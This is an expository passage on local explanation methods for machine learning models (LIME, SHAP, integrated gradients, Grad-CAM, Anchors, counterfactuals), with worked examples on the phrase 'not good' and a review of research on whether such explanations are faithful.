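1. Divide the input into units that a person can recognize. For text these are the distinct words, and for images they are superpixels.
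2. Make altered copies of the input, 5,000 by default, with some of the units switched off. For text, LIME picks at random how many words to remove and then which ones, and it deletes every occurrence of each. For images, it turns the chosen superpixels grey.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. With the default settings for text, a copy that lacks a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that lacks half has 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths has 0.02.
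5. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which units are present. Its weights are the explanation.

Write $f$ for the opaque model, $x$ for the input and $g$ for the surrogate. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which units it still has, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness weight. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's. The second, $\Omega$, penalizes complexity. In the original version, $\Omega$ is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ units, for example ten, and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best $K$ units exactly would take too long, so LIME selects $K$ units with the lasso and then fits their weights.

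This objective is itself a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A surrogate limited to ten words can never fit the model's outputs better than one allowed fifty, so a shorter explanation may be less faithful. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) adds that the size of the region matters, since an explanation that is both simple and accurate may hold only very close to the input.

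LIME can reveal problems that test accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94 percent of the test messages right. For one message, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. They also used LIME to investigate why Google's Inception network had labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". The superpixels with the largest weights covered the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments.

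The choice of units limits what LIME can express. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out superpixels won't explain why, because the colour is everywhere. The definition of "close" also affects the explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer*, a study of LIME for tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the difficulty of setting the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. If the bandwidth is very large, the surrogate has to fit the model everywhere instead of just near the decision being explained. If it is very small, only copies almost identical to the original count, and the fit has nothing to compare them with. Some settings made important features vanish from the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar effect in text. In one review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive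 one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

### "Not good" by hand

The two-word review "not good" is short enough to explain by hand. Suppose an opaque model gives these probabilities that the review is positive, depending on which words remain. The last column shows the best linear fit when all four versions have equal weight.

| Words left | Opaque model | Linear surrogate |
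|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.275 |

The surrogate starts at 0.675, adds 0.05 if "good" is present and subtracts 0.45 if "not" is present. The weight for "good" is the average output with the word, (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50, minus the average without it, (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. The same calculation for "not" gives 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45.

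The surrogate is off by 0.175 on every version. Its squared errors add up to 0.1225, while the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average add up to 0.3275. The surrogate therefore explains about 63 percent of the variance in the model's outputs (1 − 0.1225/0.3275).

The score for "not" is a fair summary because the word lowers the probability in both cases. The score of +0.05 for "good" is misleading because it averages two large, opposite effects. The word raises the probability by 0.4 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.3 after "not". Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the model hardly reacts to "good".

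One more term makes the account exact. Let $g$ and $n$ be 1 if "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f = 0.5 + 0.4\,g - 0.1\,n - 0.7\,gn .$$

The interaction term, −0.7, applies only when both words are present. It is easy to include when the text has only two words. But a text of 20 different words has 190 pairs, and an explanation with a term for every combination of words has 1,048,575 terms besides the constant. Nobody could read that many, so a usable explanation has to leave most of them out.

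The scores also depend on the equal weights. LIME's default formula gives the full phrase a weight of 1, each single word 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. If each version counts once with those weights, the fit practically ignores the empty text, and the scores become −0.30 for "good" and −0.80 for "not". Neither set of scores is wrong, because deleting "good" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, but on average over all four versions the word has a slightly positive effect.

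Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example in their 2016 argument for LIME. For "This is not bad", LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination made the review positive. A reader who knows English can probably work this out, but can't tell from the scores alone whether the model treats "bad" as praise.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one contributes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them in an explanation method called SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the units of the input, and the winnings are the model's output.

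Imagine adding the units one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes when unit $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ are present, and there are $M$ units in total, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. In the two-word review, "good" adds 0.4 if it comes first and −0.3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.05. "Not" adds −0.1 if it comes first and −0.8 if it comes second, so its value is −0.45. The equally weighted linear fit gave the same scores. They sum to −0.4, which is the change from 0.5 for the empty text to 0.1 for "not good".

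Lundberg and Lee consider every method that explains an output as a constant plus one score per unit. They prove that only Shapley values have all of three properties:

- The constant and the scores add up to the model's output for this input.
- A unit that is missing from the input has a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a unit adds at least as much in every combination as it did before, its score does not fall.

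LIME's scores may lack the first and third properties. The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values among explanations with one score per unit, but it doesn't show that one score per unit is enough. For example, adding the score for "good" to the starting value of 0.5 gives 0.55, but the model's output for "good" alone is 0.9.

Most models can't take an input with pieces missing, so SHAP fills them in. In principle, it averages the model's output over the values the missing units might have, given the ones that are present. In practice, it usually draws those values from background examples as if the units were independent, and the choice of examples changes the scores. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. The two negative words in the film review discussed earlier contributed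 −10 points to its score. If the average review contains one negative word, their SHAP value is −5, because this review has only one more than average.

Computing exact values takes too long for most inputs. With 20 units there are over a million combinations to evaluate, and filling the gaps from 100 background examples would take over 100 million runs of the model. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore works from a sample of the combinations. It fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but with a different weight for a version that has $s$ of its $M$ units:

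$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)} .$$

With these weights, the fit gives Shapley values if it includes every combination of words. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original, whereas this formula gives the most weight to versions that keep nearly all the words or almost none. For a 20-word text, a version with one word left or one word removed has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a version with ten left. The empty text and the full text have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both.

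The units can again be words for text, but for images they are usually superpixels, because a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and therefore too many combinations to test. Replacing removed units is also more awkward for images. A superpixel taken from another photograph, or filled with the average colour around it, can produce a picture unlike anything in the training set, and the model's output for that picture affects the score.

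### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion, a simpler method, covers the photograph one patch at a time, runs the model again and records how far the class score falls. For text, it deletes one word at a time. Each patch or word takes one run. In "not good", removing "good" changes the output from 0.1 to 0.4 and removing "not" changes it to 0.9, so occlusion gives "good" a score of −0.3 and "not" a score of −0.8. Because it removes only one thing at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either one may barely change the output, so both would look unimportant.

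Someone with access to the network itself can use gradients. Here, a gradient measures how fast the class score would change if one input number rose slightly. Training a network requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every pixel in a single backward pass through the layers.

The plain gradient fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which implies that the input has no influence, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

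Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this problem by starting from a baseline input $x'$ that contains no information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the slopes along the way:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

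If the model's output for "not good" follows the formula with the −0.7 interaction term, the slope for "good" falls steadily from 0.4 to −0.3 as the method fades both words in together from 0 to 1. The average slope is 0.05. The table compares this average with the other scores for the same phrase.

| Method | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Shapley values | +0.05 | −0.45 |
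| Integrated gradients | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Linear surrogate, LIME's default closeness weights | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Occlusion | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Gradient at the full phrase | −0.30 | −0.80 |

The scores of +0.05 and −0.45 depend partly on the empty text, while those of −0.30 and −0.80 depend only on small changes to the full phrase. So even when all the methods use perfect information about the model, they can give opposite results for whether "good" helped or hurt.

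Shapley values and integrated gradients can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cites counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

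Integrated gradients score every pixel in an image, which produces a much finer map than superpixels do. On a photograph of a diseased retina, the highlighted pixels lay around the edges of the lesions. But a pixel identical to the baseline always scores zero, because the score is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, the blackest part of a mole would seem to contribute nothing.

For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's embedding with zeros. The points along the path then don't correspond to any words, but the scores can still be informative. In a model that predicts the type of answer a question needs, the scores linked "how many" and "total number" to a numeric answer, as expected. They also linked the name "charles" to a yes-or-no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data.

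### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the usual way to make heat maps in medical imaging research, also uses gradients but works on a layer inside the network. It suits convolutional networks, whose layers turn a photograph into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are often as complex as object parts but still have positions in the image.

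Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first averages the slope of the class score over all $Z$ positions in each map, then uses those averages as weights:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heat}_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Suppose one feature map responds to whiskers and has a weight of 0.6 for "cat", while another responds to water and has a weight of −0.5. A position with values of 2 for whiskers and 1 for water gets a heat of 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. A position with values of 0 and 1 would get −0.5, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. The heatmap therefore shows evidence for the class but not evidence against it.

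In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The map could separate the cat from the dog in one picture, but it could not show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. To add detail, the researchers multiplied it by a finer map from another gradient method.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps looked very similar to occlusion maps but took a small fraction of the computing time. They also write that it avoids the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In their comparison, an earlier method, CAM, required a simpler final stage and retraining, which raised the network's error on ImageNet from 30.4 to 33.4 percent, while Grad-CAM left the error unchanged. This confirms that explaining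 a network afterwards can preserve accuracy that a more readable design would lose, though the map shows little about how the network computed the patterns.

### Anchors

A reader might wrongly assume that "not" has a positive weight in other reviews because it has one in "This movie is not bad". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explanations that include the conditions under which they apply. An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, whatever else the input contains. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always label it positive.

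Formally, a set of words or superpixels $A$ from the input $x$ is an anchor if

$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\bigr) \ge 0.95,$$

where $z$ is a random variation on $x$. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all variations that contain $A$. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and runs the model on more variations until it is confident about the precision. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

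Whether "not" alone is an anchor for the negative label on "not good" depends on how the method varies the text. Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with others of the same grammatical type, so "not good" can become "not bad". If the model labels that positive, the anchor needs both words, and it can then express an interaction that a list of separate scores hides. If the method only deleted words, "not" alone would be enough, because the model gives "not" a 0.4 probability of being positive and "not good" 0.1.

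Anchors can also expose odd behaviour. One model that answered questions about photographs gave the answer "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the single word "What", and the model also answered "dog" when asked about the floor.

For images, the method keeps some superpixels and replaces the rest with another photograph. Inception still gave "beagle" a probability above 90 percent in composites where the dog was under water or had a human body. This shows which parts of the dog were sufficient for the prediction, but such scenes would not occur in real photographs, so the 95 percent guarantee covers a rather artificial set of images.

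Finding an anchor took from a few seconds to a few minutes. When an input is close to the model's decision boundary, the anchor rule can be nearly as long as the input. One model gave a person a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction used nine of the twelve facts in the person's record.

### Counterfactuals

For the review "not good", a counterfactual explanation could be that the model would have labelled it positive without "not", since removing the word raises the probability of a positive label from 0.1 to 0.9. The reader can understand this without knowing about weights or averages.

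*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* finds such a change by searching for a new input $x'$ that keeps

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

as small as possible. Here $y'$ is the output one would like to see, and $d$ is the distance from the original input. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The recommended distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This favours changing a few features over changing many slightly. Starting the search from several random points can produce several different counterfactuals for the same decision.

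For text, deletions are the easiest changes to search. The 2017 paper cites an earlier method that removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult". That method couldn't add words, though adding them is sometimes the more natural change.

Useful counterfactuals are much harder to produce for images. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's label is often too faint to see, and researchers had already studied such changes as a way to fool networks. The altered photograph is technically a counterfactual, but it looks identical to the original, so the reader learns nothing useful from it. An informative counterfactual has to look like a real photograph and also be close to the original. In 2017 there was no reliable way to ensure that, and the paper advises against relying on counterfactuals for images until there is.

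Even a good counterfactual shows only one way to change the decision. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

### Access and cost

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) separates methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs from those that need its internal structure. For example, if a company's online classifier returns only a label and a probability, outside users could apply LIME but not Grad-CAM.

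| Method | What the reader gets | Access | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few words or superpixels | Outputs | 5,000 runs by default |
| Kernel SHAP | A score for every unit | Outputs and background examples | Many runs, each repeated over the background |
| Occlusion | The change in output for each word or patch | Outputs | One run per word or patch |
| Integrated gradients | A score for every pixel or word | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient passes |
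| Grad-CAM | A coarse heat map | Gradients and an inner layer | One forward and a partial backward pass |
| Anchors | A rule | Outputs | Seconds to minutes |
| Counterfactuals | A changed input | Outputs, and ideally gradients | A new search for each input |

In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a decision by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain Inception's classification of one image. Faster hardware has cut those times, although running a large language model 5,000 times still takes a lot of computation. The usual settings have barely changed. The benchmark in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still used 5,000 samples for LIME, 100 background examples for Kernel SHAP and 50 steps for integrated gradients. Carrillo and colleagues warn that methods based on random samples can explain the same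 decision differently from one run to the next.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

These methods are mostly from 2016 to 2018, but researchers and developers still rely on them. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE among the methods commonly used in practice. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work with text models. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Those who used gradient methods mostly did so alongside SHAP or LIME, to compare the results or get a different type of explanation.

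Grad-CAM is the most common explanation method in medical imaging. It accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, compared with six for SHAP. Grad-CAM and its relatives appeared in 21 of the 32 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, and SHAP in two. Nine of the 19 studies from 2026 in *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* used Grad-CAM. That review attributes Grad-CAM's popularity to its simplicity, and the slower growth of LIME and SHAP to the sampling and approximation they require.

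The preference is weaker elsewhere in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies that tested explanations with users, and found SHAP in 17 of them and Grad-CAM in seven. These reviews mainly count studies that explain their models, and many studies don't. Only 40 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used any explanation method.

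## Are local explanations faithful to the model?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong. If it agreed with the model on every input, nobody would need the original model. If explanations are right 90 percent of the time, a reader can't tell which ones are wrong, so Rudin thinks the reader can't trust any of them.

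A surrogate can also make the same predictions as a model for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate that relies on race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would then attribute those predictions to race, which the model never used. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

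Her argument doesn't apply to explanations that are part of the model's own calculation, such as the concept scores that add up to each output of Steerling-8B. It is also weaker against local explanations than against global ones. In the earlier example, deleting "not" from "not good" raised the probability of a positive label from 0.1 to 0.9. That statement leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true. An omission is an error only if it makes the explanation wrong about the inputs it covers. The linear surrogate for the same phrase was wrong in this way, since it explained only 63 percent of the variance in four outputs.

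A local explanation can therefore answer Rudin's objection if it is accurate for the inputs it covers and the reader knows which inputs those are. But a typical heat map comes with no statement of which inputs it covers and no measure of its error.

### When a local explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a reader can conclude from an explanation about the model's other predictions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the reader considers possible, $f$ the actual model, $x_0$ the input and $E$ the explanation. Then define

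$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} &= \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\},\\
\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} &= \{\, g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0) \,\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Günther and colleagues compare the set of models that fit the prediction with the set that also fit the explanation. They call an explanation informative if there is some chance that the second set allows fewer patterns of outputs than the first on a random sample of other inputs.

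If the reader knows that a model is linear, its prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the model might contain tiny wiggles, the reader can't conclude anything definite about its outputs elsewhere from its gradient at one point. For example, the functions $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ and $x - 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differ by more than 0.002, but at zero the first has a slope of 6 and the second a slope of −4.

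Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than 100 percent precision | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
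| Counterfactual that may not be the closest one | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth and functions that change at a limited rate |

They conclude that local explanations are reliable only for models that are already fairly simple. This supports Rudin, but they use "uninformative" in a strict sense. An anchor with 95 percent precision usefully shows that a random variation of the input will probably keep its label. It still counts as uninformative because the model could give any labels to a particular finite sample. The theorems show that these explanations rule nothing out for certain, not that they provide no evidence. The standard for "informative" is easy to meet, since an explanation only has to rule out some behaviour in a tiny region around the input. The proofs also cover only tabular data.

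As one remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest supplying information about the model's stability along with the explanation. They connect this to the observation that image classifiers' gradients often look like noise, though they are often readable when the network has been trained to withstand small changes to the picture. But requiring such training restricts the choice of model, which may reduce accuracy.

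### What a feature's score leaves open

SHAP and integrated gradients can also mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a lending model uses only a credit score. It gives an applicant with a score of 700 a 60 percent chance of approval, and the average over the background examples is 40 percent. SHAP values have to add up to the difference, so the credit score gets +0.20 whether the approval curve is rising, flat or falling at 700. An applicant who takes the positive value as advice to raise their credit score might be wrong.

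*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features.

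The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values near the input and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Now pick any two ways in which the output might depend on the feature near the input, such as rising and falling. The class contains a model of each kind that gives the feature exactly the same score. Any rule for telling the two kinds apart from the score alone must therefore satisfy

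$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the minimum probability of recognizing a falling model, and specificity is the minimum probability of recognizing a rising one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem does not directly cover word deletion, because a word that is either present or absent doesn't satisfy the first assumption. The sign of a word's score can still mislead. For example, "good" has a slightly positive Shapley value in "not good".

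Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Their theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further assumptions about the model.

Training might rarely produce the models in the proof, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets and explained 20 test inputs per network. They used the explanations to predict, for each feature, whether raising it would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They checked these predictions by varying the feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data,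 but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image results are less damaging than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and hardly anyone uses a heat map to learn what a slight change to one pixel would do. A map could fail this test and still mark the right region of the photograph.

To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it many times on suitably altered inputs. For example, someone might want to know whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the network's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to detect a meaningful effect over 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. That is four times as many runs as LIME uses by default, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

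### No best neighbourhood

Explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that practitioners who get conflicting explanations tend to pick one by rules of thumb such as personal preference. The paper shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the opaque one. They differ in which variations of the input they use and in how they measure the mismatch between the two models. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion compare outputs, while plain and integrated gradients compare slopes. Grad-CAM doesn't fit this description.

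Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$.

For "not good", $d$ is the sum of the opaque model's outputs for the empty text and the full phrase, minus its outputs for the two single words, or 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.7. For any linear surrogate, the same calculation gives zero. The surrogate's four errors must together account for the difference of 0.7, so at least one error is 0.175 or more. The equally weighted surrogate is off by exactly 0.175 on every version. Scores of −0.3 for "good" and −0.8 for "not" fit the full phrase and both single words perfectly, but they predict a probability of 1.2 for the empty text, an error of 0.7.

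For this model, Rudin is right that a linear explanation must be wrong somewhere. But people can choose where it is wrong, so someone who cares only about the effect of deleting one word can get an exact answer. Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood first and then using the method that matches it. They also propose that, at a minimum, a method that fits linear surrogates should be able to recover the opaque model when that model is linear.

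LIME partly passes a test of this kind. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that when LIME explains a linear model of tabular data, LIME's weights are on average proportional to the model's gradient, so it finds the right features. But the surrogate's error generally stays above zero, because LIME replaces each number with an indicator of whether it falls in the same quartile as the original. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME gives sensible explanations of linear models and small decision trees. In a later analysis of images, they found that LIME's scores for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. These results are reassuring, but the clearest ones concern models that people could interpret without LIME.

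### Tests on trained models

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a correct explanation of an opaque model to compare with, but a simple test can show that a heat map is unfaithful. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot be showing what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed. The same was true of the sharper version of Grad-CAM, which multiplies its coarse map by a guided backpropagation map. These last two methods seem to have been highlighting edges in the photograph.

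Another simple check is to compare the maps for different labels. Rudin shows maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog, and the two look essentially the same. Readers can't see this problem in papers that print only the map for the correct label. Passing either check is only weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a map can change with the weights and the label and still highlight the wrong things.

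In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) altered groups of words in 50 film reviews and measured the correlation between the change in the classifier's output and the sum of the altered words' importance scores. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the correlation was 0.92 for LIME and 0.02 for random scores. With 1,000 words, it was 0.91 for LIME and 0.78 for SHAP, which needed too much memory for the larger vocabulary. Rules from Anchors were correct only 65 percent of the time on average, although the method aims for 95 percent precision on its own variations of a text.

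This was an easy test for LIME. The classifier, which was 86.3 percent accurate, was a linear support vector machine, so it gave each word one weight and had no interactions between words, such as "not good", to explain. One score per word can describe such a model almost perfectly, but the model's own weights already do that. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence of how well LIME would explain a transformer.

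### Stability

If two runs of a sampling method explain the same decision differently, at least one of them must be an inaccurate estimate of what the method computes. Taking more samples reduces this problem, and Cesarini and colleagues found that LIME gave the same explanations when they changed the random seed. A trustworthy explanation needs this stability, but a stable explanation can still be wrong because the method can make the same mistake on every run.

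Faithful explanations can also change when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that carry nearly the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data. The random seed used in training may determine which one the model mainly relies on. They prove that no ranking of such features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. The proof takes two almost equally accurate models, one relying more on the first feature and the other more on the second. A ranking without ties that reflects each model must therefore differ between them.

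Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent. Their results concern a feature's average importance over many inputs, and most of the data are tabular. The same problem seems likely in photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Such instability doesn't show that any of the explanations is unfaithful. If one model relies on income and its replacement relies on debt, a faithful method should explain them differently. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie when the features are interchangeable. This is a sensible way to learn which features matter in the data, but a rejected applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision, and that model may well have relied on only one of the two features.

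Instability can also be deliberate. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which people manipulated explanations to hide what a model was doing, and another showing that such manipulation is hard to detect.

### Deleting the important parts

Researchers most often test a heat map by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how quickly the class score falls. If the score falls much faster than when they remove pixels at random, those pixels seem to matter to the prediction. For text, they delete the highest-scoring words.

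The altered photographs in this test look unlike anything in the training set, so a network that has never seen a bird with a grey rectangle for a head may change its answer because of the rectangle rather than the missing head. The test also favours methods such as occlusion, which compute their scores by the same kind of deletion.

Changing how the gaps are filled replaces one problem with another. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) describes three options. A fixed colour or pixels from other photographs can look unnatural, which is also a problem for SHAP. Pixels chosen to fit the rest of the photograph look natural but can restore the evidence that was removed. For example, if someone removes a cardinal's red crest and fills the gap to match the rest of the bird, the result may be another red crest.

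Some medical studies test heat maps by comparing them with regions that doctors have marked, rather than by deleting parts of the image. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat map methods on chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines of each abnormality. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods located abnormalities significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes.

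That comparison measures plausibility, because the radiologists marked what a doctor would look at, not what the network used. Suppose a network recognizes pneumonia by a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the corner and get a very low score, while an unfaithful map that always highlighted the lungs might score well. A low score could therefore mean that the map is unfaithful or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, and the score alone doesn't show which.

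### Sufficient parts of an image

Several newer methods produce a narrower claim that anyone can check, namely that a particular part of the input is enough by itself for the model to give the same label. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used the program ReX to find such parts for 15 ImageNet classifiers. ReX divides a photograph into four regions, blanks out different combinations and keeps dividing the regions that preserve the label. After many repetitions, it ranks the pixels by how much they seem to contribute to the label. It then adds them to a blank image in that order until the model gives the original label.

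On 1,000 photographs, the average set of pixels covered between 5 and 25 percent of the image, depending on the model. Large recent networks had the smallest sets and older Inception networks the largest. All 15 models needed more pixels on average when their label was wrong. The models also used different parts of the same picture. For one photograph of a seashell, the pixels from a ResNet lay in a completely different area from those of the other models shown.

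Such a set of pixels answers part of Rudin's objection, because anyone can blank out the rest of the photograph, run the model again and confirm that the label stays the same. But the result holds only for the blank background used, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the altered images lie outside the training distribution. The model may also have very low confidence in the label. A photograph can contain several sufficient sets, so finding one doesn't show that the model relied on it when labelling the whole photograph. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid the word "explanation", partly because many of the sets are so small that a person might not learn much from them.

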